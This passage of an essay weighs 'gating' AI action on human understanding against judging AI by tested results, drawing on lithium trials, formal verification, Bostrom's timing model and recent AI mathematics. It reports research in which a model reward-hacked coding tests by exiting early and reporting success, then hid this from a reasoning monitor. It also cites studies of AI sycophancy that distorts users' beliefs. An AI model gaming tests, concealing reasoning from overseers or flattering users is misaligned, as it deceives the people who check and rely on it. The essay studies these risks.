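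Strategy-stealing can fail even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), imagined an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and a rival that wants to fill it with happiness. Both need resources first, so they can behave identically until the end. He contrasted them with "locust-like" agents, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. These agents might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and anyone who copied them would destroy a galaxy they wanted to use. The first two AIs might agree with each other to slow down, but nobody could make that deal with locust-like agents, because they like burning galaxies.

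An AI that looks after people has other handicaps. It has fragile bodies to protect, which its rival may not. It may refuse to lie or to exploit anyone, and it may lose ground while it considers whether a strategy is wrong. Carlsmith concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption "may well be false in important ways", though how much this matters depends on unknowns such as whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space. The obvious remedy is to prevent the most dangerous competitors from arising, or to limit how far they can grow. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but finds the necessary control frightening. If that is right, decoupling would still need some restriction of the kind it was meant to replace.

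Wei Dai raised a different problem in an earlier online discussion with Christiano. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and a user who cannot understand a subtle strategy is unlikely to ask for it. Christiano answered that the relevant wish is closer to "get me influence that I can use later, and make sure I stay in control of it", as the user would understand those words after reflection, than to "start a car company". The AI could then use methods that the user would never have thought of. Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow wishes to argue that the AI was safe and on much broader ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano clarified the terms and doubted that they hid a serious problem. But the broader the wish, the more the AI has to interpret it, and "in control" may no longer have a definite meaning in a strange enough world.

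A commenter on the 2021 essay made the related point that, in a sufficiently strange conflict, the owner may not know what they want their AI to do, and the AI may not be able to work it out. The owner would then have to deliberate about the competition to take part in it, so deliberation and competition would no longer be separate.

### Manipulation that nobody can detect

Someone can be well fed, healthy and unharmed and still be manipulated. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. A viewer notices nothing odd about it, but five years later decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Simple questions about the viewer's safety all have reassuring answers. Every person in the chain of delegation also looks trustworthy, yet an AI that followed the final person's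 judgment would help make the paperclips.

Narrow elicitation cannot catch this manipulation, because when a clever plan works for reasons people do not understand, it looks the same as ordinary chance. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a remedy that does not require anyone to recognise the manipulation. They rely on such manipulation being rare by default. The marketer had to search through a great many advertisements to find one with this effect, and the viewer would beforehand have been equally happy to see almost any of the others. So the AI should estimate what the viewer would have concluded after seeing each of them, and use the average of those conclusions.

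Suppose there are 1,000 such advertisements. The viewer would rate a world full of paperclips at +10 after seeing the marketer's advertisement, and at −1 after seeing any one of the other 999. The average rating is about −0.99, so the AI does not help with the paperclips, even though nobody has worked out what the marketer's advertisement did.

The result depends on how extreme a rating each version of the viewer is allowed to give. If the convert rated the paperclip world at +10,000, that single fanatic would outweigh everyone else and raise the average to about +9. The ratings would need some common scale or limit.

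The AI also has to know which alternatives to include. It can compare the actions it considered when the danger comes from its own actions, but when the danger comes from an attacker, it has to work out what the attacker might have done instead. It may know that an attacker exists without being able to reconstruct the options the attacker considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that whatever rough reasoning lets the AI predict the attack would also let it predict the alternatives, which they call plausible but far from certain.

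The AI itself might find it easier to make its owner content than to earn anything in a competitive economy. The report's answer is that a future should be judged by people who don't live in it. The AI would then gain nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please. However, the judges may want different things than anyone living in that future, a complication the report leaves open.

Averaging works only if most of the alternatives leave people's judgment intact. It fails for the slightly altered atmosphere, in which people go mad in nearly every future, and it may also fail for something as ordinary as flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants for their potential to distort users' view of reality. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the assistant emphatically agrees with what the user already believes. Invented facts were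 less common. Users often sought this agreement and built on it, and in most groups of conversations the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on.

The study assessed the potential for harm, so it does not show how many people ended up with false beliefs. But its findings do not fit the idea that the threat is a rare attack by a brilliant marketer. If everyone talks to an agreeable assistant every day, nearly all of their possible future selves will have done so too, and the average across those selves will include the distortion. The people in the chain might also prefer successors who feel sure of themselves.

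### Persuasion and late agreements

Decoupling becomes harder once Alice and Bob talk to each other. They need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't, and because good arguments for a view often come from people who take it seriously. But each also has a reason to leave out inconvenient facts or exploit the other's fears. If being cleverer makes it easier to manipulate a rival, both have a reason to enhance their minds quickly, even if they would rather go slowly.

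Christiano had no clean solution and did not expect to separate competition completely from deliberation here. Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time, but then they would stop learning from each other, and either might come back intending to deceive. They could agree on rules against manipulation, but they would have to define it and find a way to detect it. Another commenter feared that small groups whose members trusted one another might still think well but be unable to share what they learned, because outsiders would suspect a trick.

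Alice and Bob may also run out of time to agree. While neither knows who will end up more powerful, both have a reason to promise that the winner will treat the loser with respect. If they talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, one of them may win before they have agreed on anything, and the winner then has much less reason to make the promise. If they hurry, they may have to accept terms they have not thought through.

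A minimal early agreement might help. Alice and Bob could promise not to look at the result until they had worked out something better. Or they could promise to divide the winnings later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to if neither had known who won. Christiano called such ideas weird, but he worried less about this problem than about persuasion. Someone would have to enforce either promise, possibly against the more powerful side.

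A gate would not stop people from manipulating one another either. But if both sides observed it, it would slow some of the changes in power that make early agreements urgent.

### How much bad deliberation might cost

Competition also does some good, as Christiano acknowledged. A community that reasons badly about facts tends to lose influence to communities that reason better. If AIs protected everyone's share of the world regardless of how well they reasoned, that community could keep its share and spend it on something that nobody would want after reflection. Everyone else would have to wait for its members to start reasoning better.

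Dai replied in the comments that the problem might go much deeper, since competition may be the only reason deliberation has got as far as it has. Modern standards of evidence came largely from the European Enlightenment, and in Dai's account they spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. Without such pressure, standards might drift as fashions do, since people hold some beliefs partly to show which group they belong to. New technology can also unintentionally disrupt these standards, as Dai thought cable news and social media had done.

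Dai estimated that people would lose "easily" more than half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. Christiano guessed about 20%, half from failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid and half from harder ones. Competition might prevent about half of the easier failures and few of the harder ones, so on Christiano's figures, people would lose roughly 5% of the potential value by removing competitive pressure. Christiano could accept that loss for the benefits of decoupling deliberation from competition. If Dai is right that good deliberation is impossible without competition, the loss could be far larger.

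The two also disagreed about whether societies recover. Christiano saw little evidence that they decline permanently. Dai replied that nobody could have such evidence about the far future, pointed to what looked like a serious decline already under way, and asked what would make people "snap out of" bad ideas. Christiano worried most that someone would use AI to lock in a mistaken view before they could change their mind, and was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment even when people wanted to make them. Both sets of odds are guesses, but even the more optimistic one puts a fifth of the future at risk after AI has done what its owners asked. Christiano considered bad deliberation comparable in importance to AI alignment.

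Dai's argument also counts against a gate, because a society that deliberates badly may open domains it should have kept closed. But the protective view depends more on future people becoming wiser, since AI would act now and they would have to put the results to good use.

### Where protection and the gate part

Both approaches leave the largest questions of value to people in the future, and both let AI use methods that nobody can explain. They differ on actions that would leave people safe and able to choose later, but whose results nobody can yet compare with the alternatives. The protective view allows these actions, while a gate blocks them until people can make the comparison.

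People who take the protective view would ask whether the soil bacterium could make anyone ill, whether it would reduce harvests, and whether fields could return to their earlier state. If the answers were reassuring, the AI could release it before anyone had worked out what "healthy" soil should mean. If nobody could ever remove the bacterium, releasing it would close off options, and the AI would have a strong reason not to. So the two approaches would often agree about irreversible actions, as long as people thought to ask whether the actions could be undone.

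They would disagree more sharply about Dai's accidentally evolved game creatures. Suppose an AI could earn a great deal of money by running simulations of millions of them. No person would be in danger, the money would give later people more choices, and the AI could stop at any time. Nobody today knows whether the creatures are sentient. A century later, wiser people might conclude that the creatures had suffered terribly. They could end the simulations then, but they could do nothing for the creatures that had already lived in them. A gate would have prevented the simulations, and people would have gone without the money.

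## The case for judging AI by tested results

Keeping AI from running those simulations would cost people money. In other domains, a gate could deprive them of cures and better harvests. People who would rather judge AI by tested results think most of this loss is unnecessary, because people can see whether an action worked without understanding the domain. They would let an AI try an action on a small scale, compare the results with what happens without it, and extend it if the results are better.

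A gate does not require people to explain a mechanism either. The two sides disagree about actions that have done well on every available measure when people have not yet worked out what to measure. Supporters of testing would allow these actions and correct any mistakes later, while supporters of a gate would wait.

### A drug that works for unknown reasons

Doctors have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it works. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade wrongly suspected that a toxin in patients' urine caused mania. While testing this idea on guinea pigs, he injected some with lithium salts and noticed that they became calm. He then gave lithium to ten patients with mania, and all of them improved.

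A Danish trial published in 1970 gave much stronger evidence. Poul Christian Baastrup, Mogens Schou and colleagues studied 84 patients taking lithium. They switched 39 of them to a placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew which ones. Within five months, 21 of the 39 had relapsed, compared with none of the 45 who stayed on lithium. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for mania the same year. Researchers have since found several enzymes that lithium affects, but still do not know which of its effects steadies a patient's mood.

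The trial could stand in for an explanation because four conditions held:

1. People could recognise a good result. Patients, relatives and psychiatrists usually agree about whether someone is having a manic episode.
2. The result came within months.
3. Lithium affected only the people who took it, and they could stop.
4. A lithium pill has the same effect whether or not anyone is measuring it.

The first condition is close to what a gate requires, so a gate would not hold back a drug like lithium just because no one could explain how it works.

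### Proofs that a computer can check

Software allows a stricter kind of test. Programmers often look for mistakes by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing cannot show that a program has no mistakes, because nobody can try every input. A formal proof can cover every possible input. It derives a statement about what the program will do from a mathematical description of the program, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies each logical step.

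Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof and found bugs that had escaped detection for years, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

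Nobody has to read all those lines. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify. Mathematicians likewise confirmed an AI's counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture within a day, though one of them said it would be nice to have the story behind the counterexample (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

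The guarantee is strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a fuzzing program feeds data into a library. The proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, within a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. They do not cover larger inputs, code that the entry points never reach, or any way a real machine differs from the model.

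A library that never crashes can also do the wrong thing. An image decoder could turn every photograph upside down without violating any of these properties. Even a simple requirement is easy to state badly. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of names, and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that requirement, so the programmer also has to require the output to contain the same names as the input.

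Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that this still takes expertise. But Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

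Gavran (2026) writes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that AI coding agents leave "a hole in our understanding" of the programs they write. Proofs are one way to make up for not understanding how the code works, but people still have to know what they want it to do. If an AI writes the specification as well as the code, it might choose a property that is true but too weak to be useful, much as the model in the first MONA experiment wrote tests that were far too easy. For some goals, such as healthy soil, no one could yet write a specification.

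### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, waiting a year to use it would result in about six million preventable deaths.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on existential risk, builds a model around this downside in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In the paper, he counts only the interests of people who are alive now.

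The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

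A second version allows for delay, during which safety research reduces the risk while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the chance of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now.

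If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of zero for an initial risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and 9.4 years for 50%. In the last case, the formula implies a launch when there is still a 19% chance that everyone will die, because by then another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than ordinary deaths would take away.

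These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, a society facing a 50% risk should launch immediately. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the same society should wait 29 years.

Later versions assume that safety research goes fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. Under this assumption, it is usually best to pause at that point for months or a few years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like a gate, this approach lets people build and study a system before it acts widely.

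Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might push development into secret or military programmes, or create a powerful apparatus of control. People might keep finding reasons to put off the launch until a temporary delay became permanent. Rules that allowed deployment once a system met safety standards might be better than a ban in theory, but Bostrom thinks it could be hard to make the standards precise enough. A gate based on understanding would have the same problem, since someone has to decide when people understand a domain well enough.

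The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the paper's calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would still quote it as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied that the view the paper examines may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. The paper says that its analysis does not support any particular policy.

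Averaging life expectancy also hides who gains and who loses. If survivors live for 1,400 years, the average is the same whether there is a 97% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 97% of people die. Few people would consider the second a good trade for humanity. Bostrom's more complicated models partly account for dislike of risk, and he separately argues that fairness favours launching sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

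The model's main limitation when applied to a gate is that it represents superintelligence as a single launch. A gate could open medicine to AI long before it opened the simulation of possibly sentient creatures, and most of the lives in Bostrom's calculation depend on medicine. Bostrom notes that specialised AI could produce cures for ageing before any launch, and that these cures would make longer delays worthwhile. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 once the yearly risk of death has fallen to that of a healthy 20-year-old. The harm from delay is therefore a good reason to open medicine early, but a much weaker reason to hurry in other domains.

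Testing takes time too. Bostrom expects new treatments to save few lives at first, because many must go through long clinical trials before they reach large numbers of people.

### Limits on how fast people adopt AI

A gate might be unnecessary if society already absorbs new technology slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were nothing like a separate species. They distinguish the invention of a technology from its development into useful products and its spread through society. In an example from Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, the invention is a new language model, the product is a legal research tool built on it, and the spread is law firms' adoption of the tool.

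Narayanan and Kapoor think that in areas where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulations change slowly. If so, people would have plenty of time to test AI in limited uses and learn from the results. This would also weaken Bostrom's case for speed, since a cure saves few lives in its first year if hospitals take twenty years to adopt it.

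Adoption also reveals things that earlier tests miss. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. For example, many hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and its developer had reported good accuracy. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked it on their own hospital's patients in 2021, it missed two thirds of the cases.

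By the time of that study, though, hundreds of hospitals were using the program. Institutions can be slow to adopt something and still adopt it before anyone has checked it properly. When they are reliably cautious, it is often because a rule makes them wait, as with drug approval. That is a reason to extend such rules to new kinds of action rather than do without them.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens suggested that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and argued that better governance and alignment research are urgent. Formal verification shows that adoption can be quick. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring it into the mainstream, and by November 2026 Keles thought it hard to deny that this had happened. Programmers can adopt a new tool more easily than hospitals can, so this does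 not refute the claim that adoption is slow in dangerous areas. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned against changing one's view of AI's future because of one disappointing product, and the same caution applies to one rapid success.

The larger uncertainty is whether these limits would apply to AI that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it. A hospital has to choose a new program, train its staff and change its routines, but an AI that already controls money and laboratories could act on a new idea the same day.

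### When tests mislead

The Danish lithium trial lasted five months. In 1977 another group of Danish researchers reported kidney damage in patients who had taken the drug for years. Doctors now check lithium patients' kidneys regularly, so people can manage some late harms by testing, as long as they keep measuring and can still stop using whatever causes the harm. But if AI introduced hundreds of new materials and microbes in the years before a harm appeared, people might not be able to tell which one had caused it.

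More testing does not help if people measure the wrong thing. In the 1990s, vets in South Asia began giving cattle a painkiller called diclofenac, which worked well. Vultures that ate the carcasses of treated cattle died of kidney failure. Some species had lost more than 95% of their birds by the time Lindsay Oaks and colleagues identified the cause in 2004. To foresee the problem, someone needed to know enough about the countryside to ask what happens to dead cattle. A longer trial in cattle would not have revealed it, because the drug did not harm them.

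Irreversible actions are difficult to test because testing them may require taking them. If the soil bacterium can survive and spread, releasing it on one farm may eventually spread it to all of them, leaving no untreated fields for comparison. Rare disasters are also difficult to rule out by testing. After n safe trials in a row, the chance of disaster on each trial could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a one-in-a-million risk would therefore take about three million safe trials, which people could run with a computer program but not with a new kind of organism.

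An AI can also learn to pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. For *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write code and rewarded it when the code passed a set of tests. The model learned to make its program quit early and report success before all the tests had run, and it began to use this trick widely.

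A second model, used as a monitor, could often catch the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning, which sometimes stated the plan openly. The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated but passed the monitor's check because it no longer wrote about cheating.

Such behaviour would undermine the safety tests in Bostrom's most detailed model. In this model, a system's chance of causing catastrophe has seven possible values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely at first, and a system with risk r fails each test with probability r. Without safety work between tests, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a second to about 12%. But if every system had learned to pass, safe or not, the estimate should stay at 50% after any number of passes.

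### Where testing is enough

Lithium and the software proofs show that people need much less understanding than a gate's strictest supporters might ask for. Making doctors wait for an explanation of lithium would have harmed patients for no good reason. But these examples do not show that people can do without judging outcomes, because testing works best where people already know what they want, and a gate would let AI act in those domains too.

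| Domain | Can testing open it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for a recognisable illness | Yes, if doctors keep checking for late harms | People can tell who is better, and patients can stop |
| Software with an exact requirement | Yes, for that requirement | A proof covers every permitted input |
| A redesigned payment system | In stages, while the old system stays ready | People can switch back, but a rare crisis may reveal new faults |
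| Microbes that persist in open soil | No | Nobody can recall them or list all their effects |
| Simulations of possibly sentient creatures | No | Nobody knows which measurement would reveal suffering |
| Changes to people's own judgment | No | The change may affect how people read the results |
| Broad authority for a highly capable AI | Not from its behaviour alone | It may have learned to pass the tests |

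## How fast people learn and how fast AI discovers

A gate would keep some domains closed even after every useful test had been done, because people would still have to learn how to judge the outcomes. How much people lose by waiting depends partly on the clearance rate, which is the number of new domains per year that people come to understand well enough to open. If AI becomes able to act in new domains faster than people clear them, a backlog of closed domains builds up. Nobody has measured either rate directly, but there are measurements of related things, such as how long scientists train and how soon mathematicians can explain a proof that an AI has found.

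### Ten bits per second

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared many human activities in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) and estimated that people act on information at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded memorised a scrambled cube in about five and a half seconds. Specifying one of the cube's roughly 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements takes about 65 bits, so the champion took in about 12 bits per second. The senses gather information roughly a hundred million times as fast as people act on it.

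Comparing this figure with a computer's speed does not show that people could never keep up with AI, because the figure does not measure understanding. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate is the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person removes each second. In typing, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. A student who copies out a proof scores the same whether or not they follow it. The student could type a famous theorem in under a minute and then need years to grasp what it means. Much of that time goes into practising and rearranging what the student has already taken in, which the bit rate does not measure.

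### Years before a first contribution

The economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation has more to learn than the last before it can add anything to a field, which he calls the "burden of knowledge". In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors typically began active research at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century, and at about 31 by the end. In an earlier paper on US patents, he found that inventors were also becoming more specialised and working in larger teams, as one would expect if people cope with the burden by each learning a smaller part of the field.

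If training takes this long, most of the experts who could clear a domain in the next few years have already started their careers. A government could not double the number of soil ecologists within a year, for example. As specialists become narrower, more of them also have to pool what they know before anyone can judge an action with wide effects.

But Jones's figures may overstate how slow people would be at a gate. Longer degrees and fewer research jobs can delay a first contribution even if learning takes no longer. People can also often judge a result long before they could have produced it. Psychiatrists, for example, could see that lithium worked without knowing enough to invent a better drug.

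More discoveries may not help people learn faster. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it produced about 100,000. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers rely on the ones everyone already knows.

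If they are right, a large increase in AI discoveries could slow the rate at which people come to understand them, as well as add to the number not yet understood. However, citations are an imperfect guide to what people have understood. Scientists also mostly choose for themselves what to read, whereas a body that decided when AI could act in a new domain could pay a group of people to study one neglected domain until they understood it.

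### Two years of review and 60 hours of work

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength, after 60 hours of work by the model. Cryptographers count key strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

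The comparison is only approximate. Two years is calendar time, during which the reviewers also had other candidates and other work, and nobody added up their hours. Sixty hours is the time for a success that Anthropic chose to publish, so it does not show how long the model would take on an average scheme or how often it would fail.

Both figures also cover the search for a flaw, whereas the clearance rate depends on how long people take to understand something once AI has found it. People understood this attack quickly. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, assessed it the next day. The post noted that the attack came with real code, which ran in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK provided by the designers as a challenge, and that it extended well-known tools and used no fundamentally new mathematics. Experts had missed the attack for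 two years, but they already knew everything they needed to follow it. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to the website PostQuantum.com.

### Theorems in bulk

Mathematics has many more results to compare. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

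Many of the new results came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) summarised what was known about them four days later in *On mass-produced math*. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the papers solved their problem fully and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. The model produced results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for new mathematics.

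Companies may choose problems that suit their systems or leave out failures. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) therefore points to First Proof, an independent project that collects research problems whose solutions their contributors know but have never posted online. In its second batch, experts refereed four AI systems' answers to ten problems. For seven of them, at least one system gave an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The systems used models that were public in May 2026, before the year's largest results.

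Tao divides the life of a proof into five stages. Someone generates it, verifies it and writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and finally the field adds it to the textbooks, often in a more general form and with a better argument. Tao expects proofs to pile up before each of the later stages. Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and the one AI can speed up least, because it requires broad agreement about what matters.

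Verification has become faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reports that in early September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can check. By 9 November they could do it in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast. Another company did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages and had never been fully understood by any one person. Mathematicians relied on results too large for any of them to hold in mind long before AI began proving theorems.

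### How much mathematicians have digested

People's progress has been much less even. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full Riemann hypothesis states that certain numbers, called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line, which would limit how irregular the spacing of prime numbers can be. The weaker version states only that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they might lie.

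Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that within 13 days, number theorists had worked through the proof and begun to work out its consequences. They had expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one combined familiar ideas in a surprising way. It relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and both helped to analyze it.

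A proof about the six-dimensional sphere was harder to absorb. On 23 August Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the sphere has a complex structure, meaning that one can consistently label its points with triplets of complex numbers. Mathematicians had wondered about this since 1947. Alpöge's paper, written with Claude, was nearly 100 pages long and hard to follow. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois wrote a clearer account, and a researcher at OpenAI produced a formal proof of a version of the statement. Even then, the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes, who writes *Transformation*, that the work of digesting the argument and connecting it with the formal proof had "just begun".

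Nobody can yet explain the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge, working with Claude, released on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof and left the explanation of its ideas to later work.

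Alpöge had also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated in 2019, from 190 studies, that adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute. If each page had 500 words, reading it once at that speed would take more than four years of full-time work, and learning the mathematics would take longer.

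The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted from a news report in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years (reported in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last. The first was a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe the flow of an ideal fluid. Torres, summarising Tao's post, notes that on a first look the Riemann proof draws on much of the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. Both areas are large and difficult, and few people know both well, so only a small group can start working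 through it.

A readable text does not always help people understand what the computer checked. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of real fluids. The three showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A mathematician who spent a month on the written proof would have learned a different argument from the one the computer verified.

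The quasi-Riemann proof went quickly because it used familiar ideas and the people who knew them best were available. If each of the 372 October results were that easy and took a group of specialists 13 days, one group would need about 13 years to get through them all. Many groups can work at once, but some fields have only a few people who could join one, and most of those people would rather work on their own problems.

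Some scholars think results have little value until people understand them. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, so they do not count the Lean code as one. Even if they are right about the purpose of mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis is still true, and people can use it in other proofs without knowing why it holds.

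### Judging a result before digesting it

Cryptographers have shown that people can sometimes judge a difficult result long before they fully understand it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the security of lattice cryptography depends on how hard it is to find very short steps between the points. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in a time that grows far more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem. If it applied to systems in use, it could expose a great deal of private data once large quantum computers existed.

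The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, issued its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* before the end of November. The panel found that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards that rely on lattices. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep replacing their older systems. On 3 December, NIST, the US standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

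The panel probably needed to see the papers early to answer that fast, and its answer was only a first assessment. But it could give useful advice without explaining every idea in the four papers, because it had a definite question to answer: whether anyone could use the algorithm to break particular systems with particular key sizes. Cryptographers had spent decades agreeing on how to measure an attack and what would count as a break. The proofs were also machine-checked, so the panel could concentrate on what the theorems implied.

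A gate requires something closer to this than to full digestion. In a mature field, with agreed measures and enough experts, the delay may be days. The soil scientists, who had no agreed measure of healthy soil, needed several seasons.

### Code faster than anyone can read it

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in a different programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and he reports that the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

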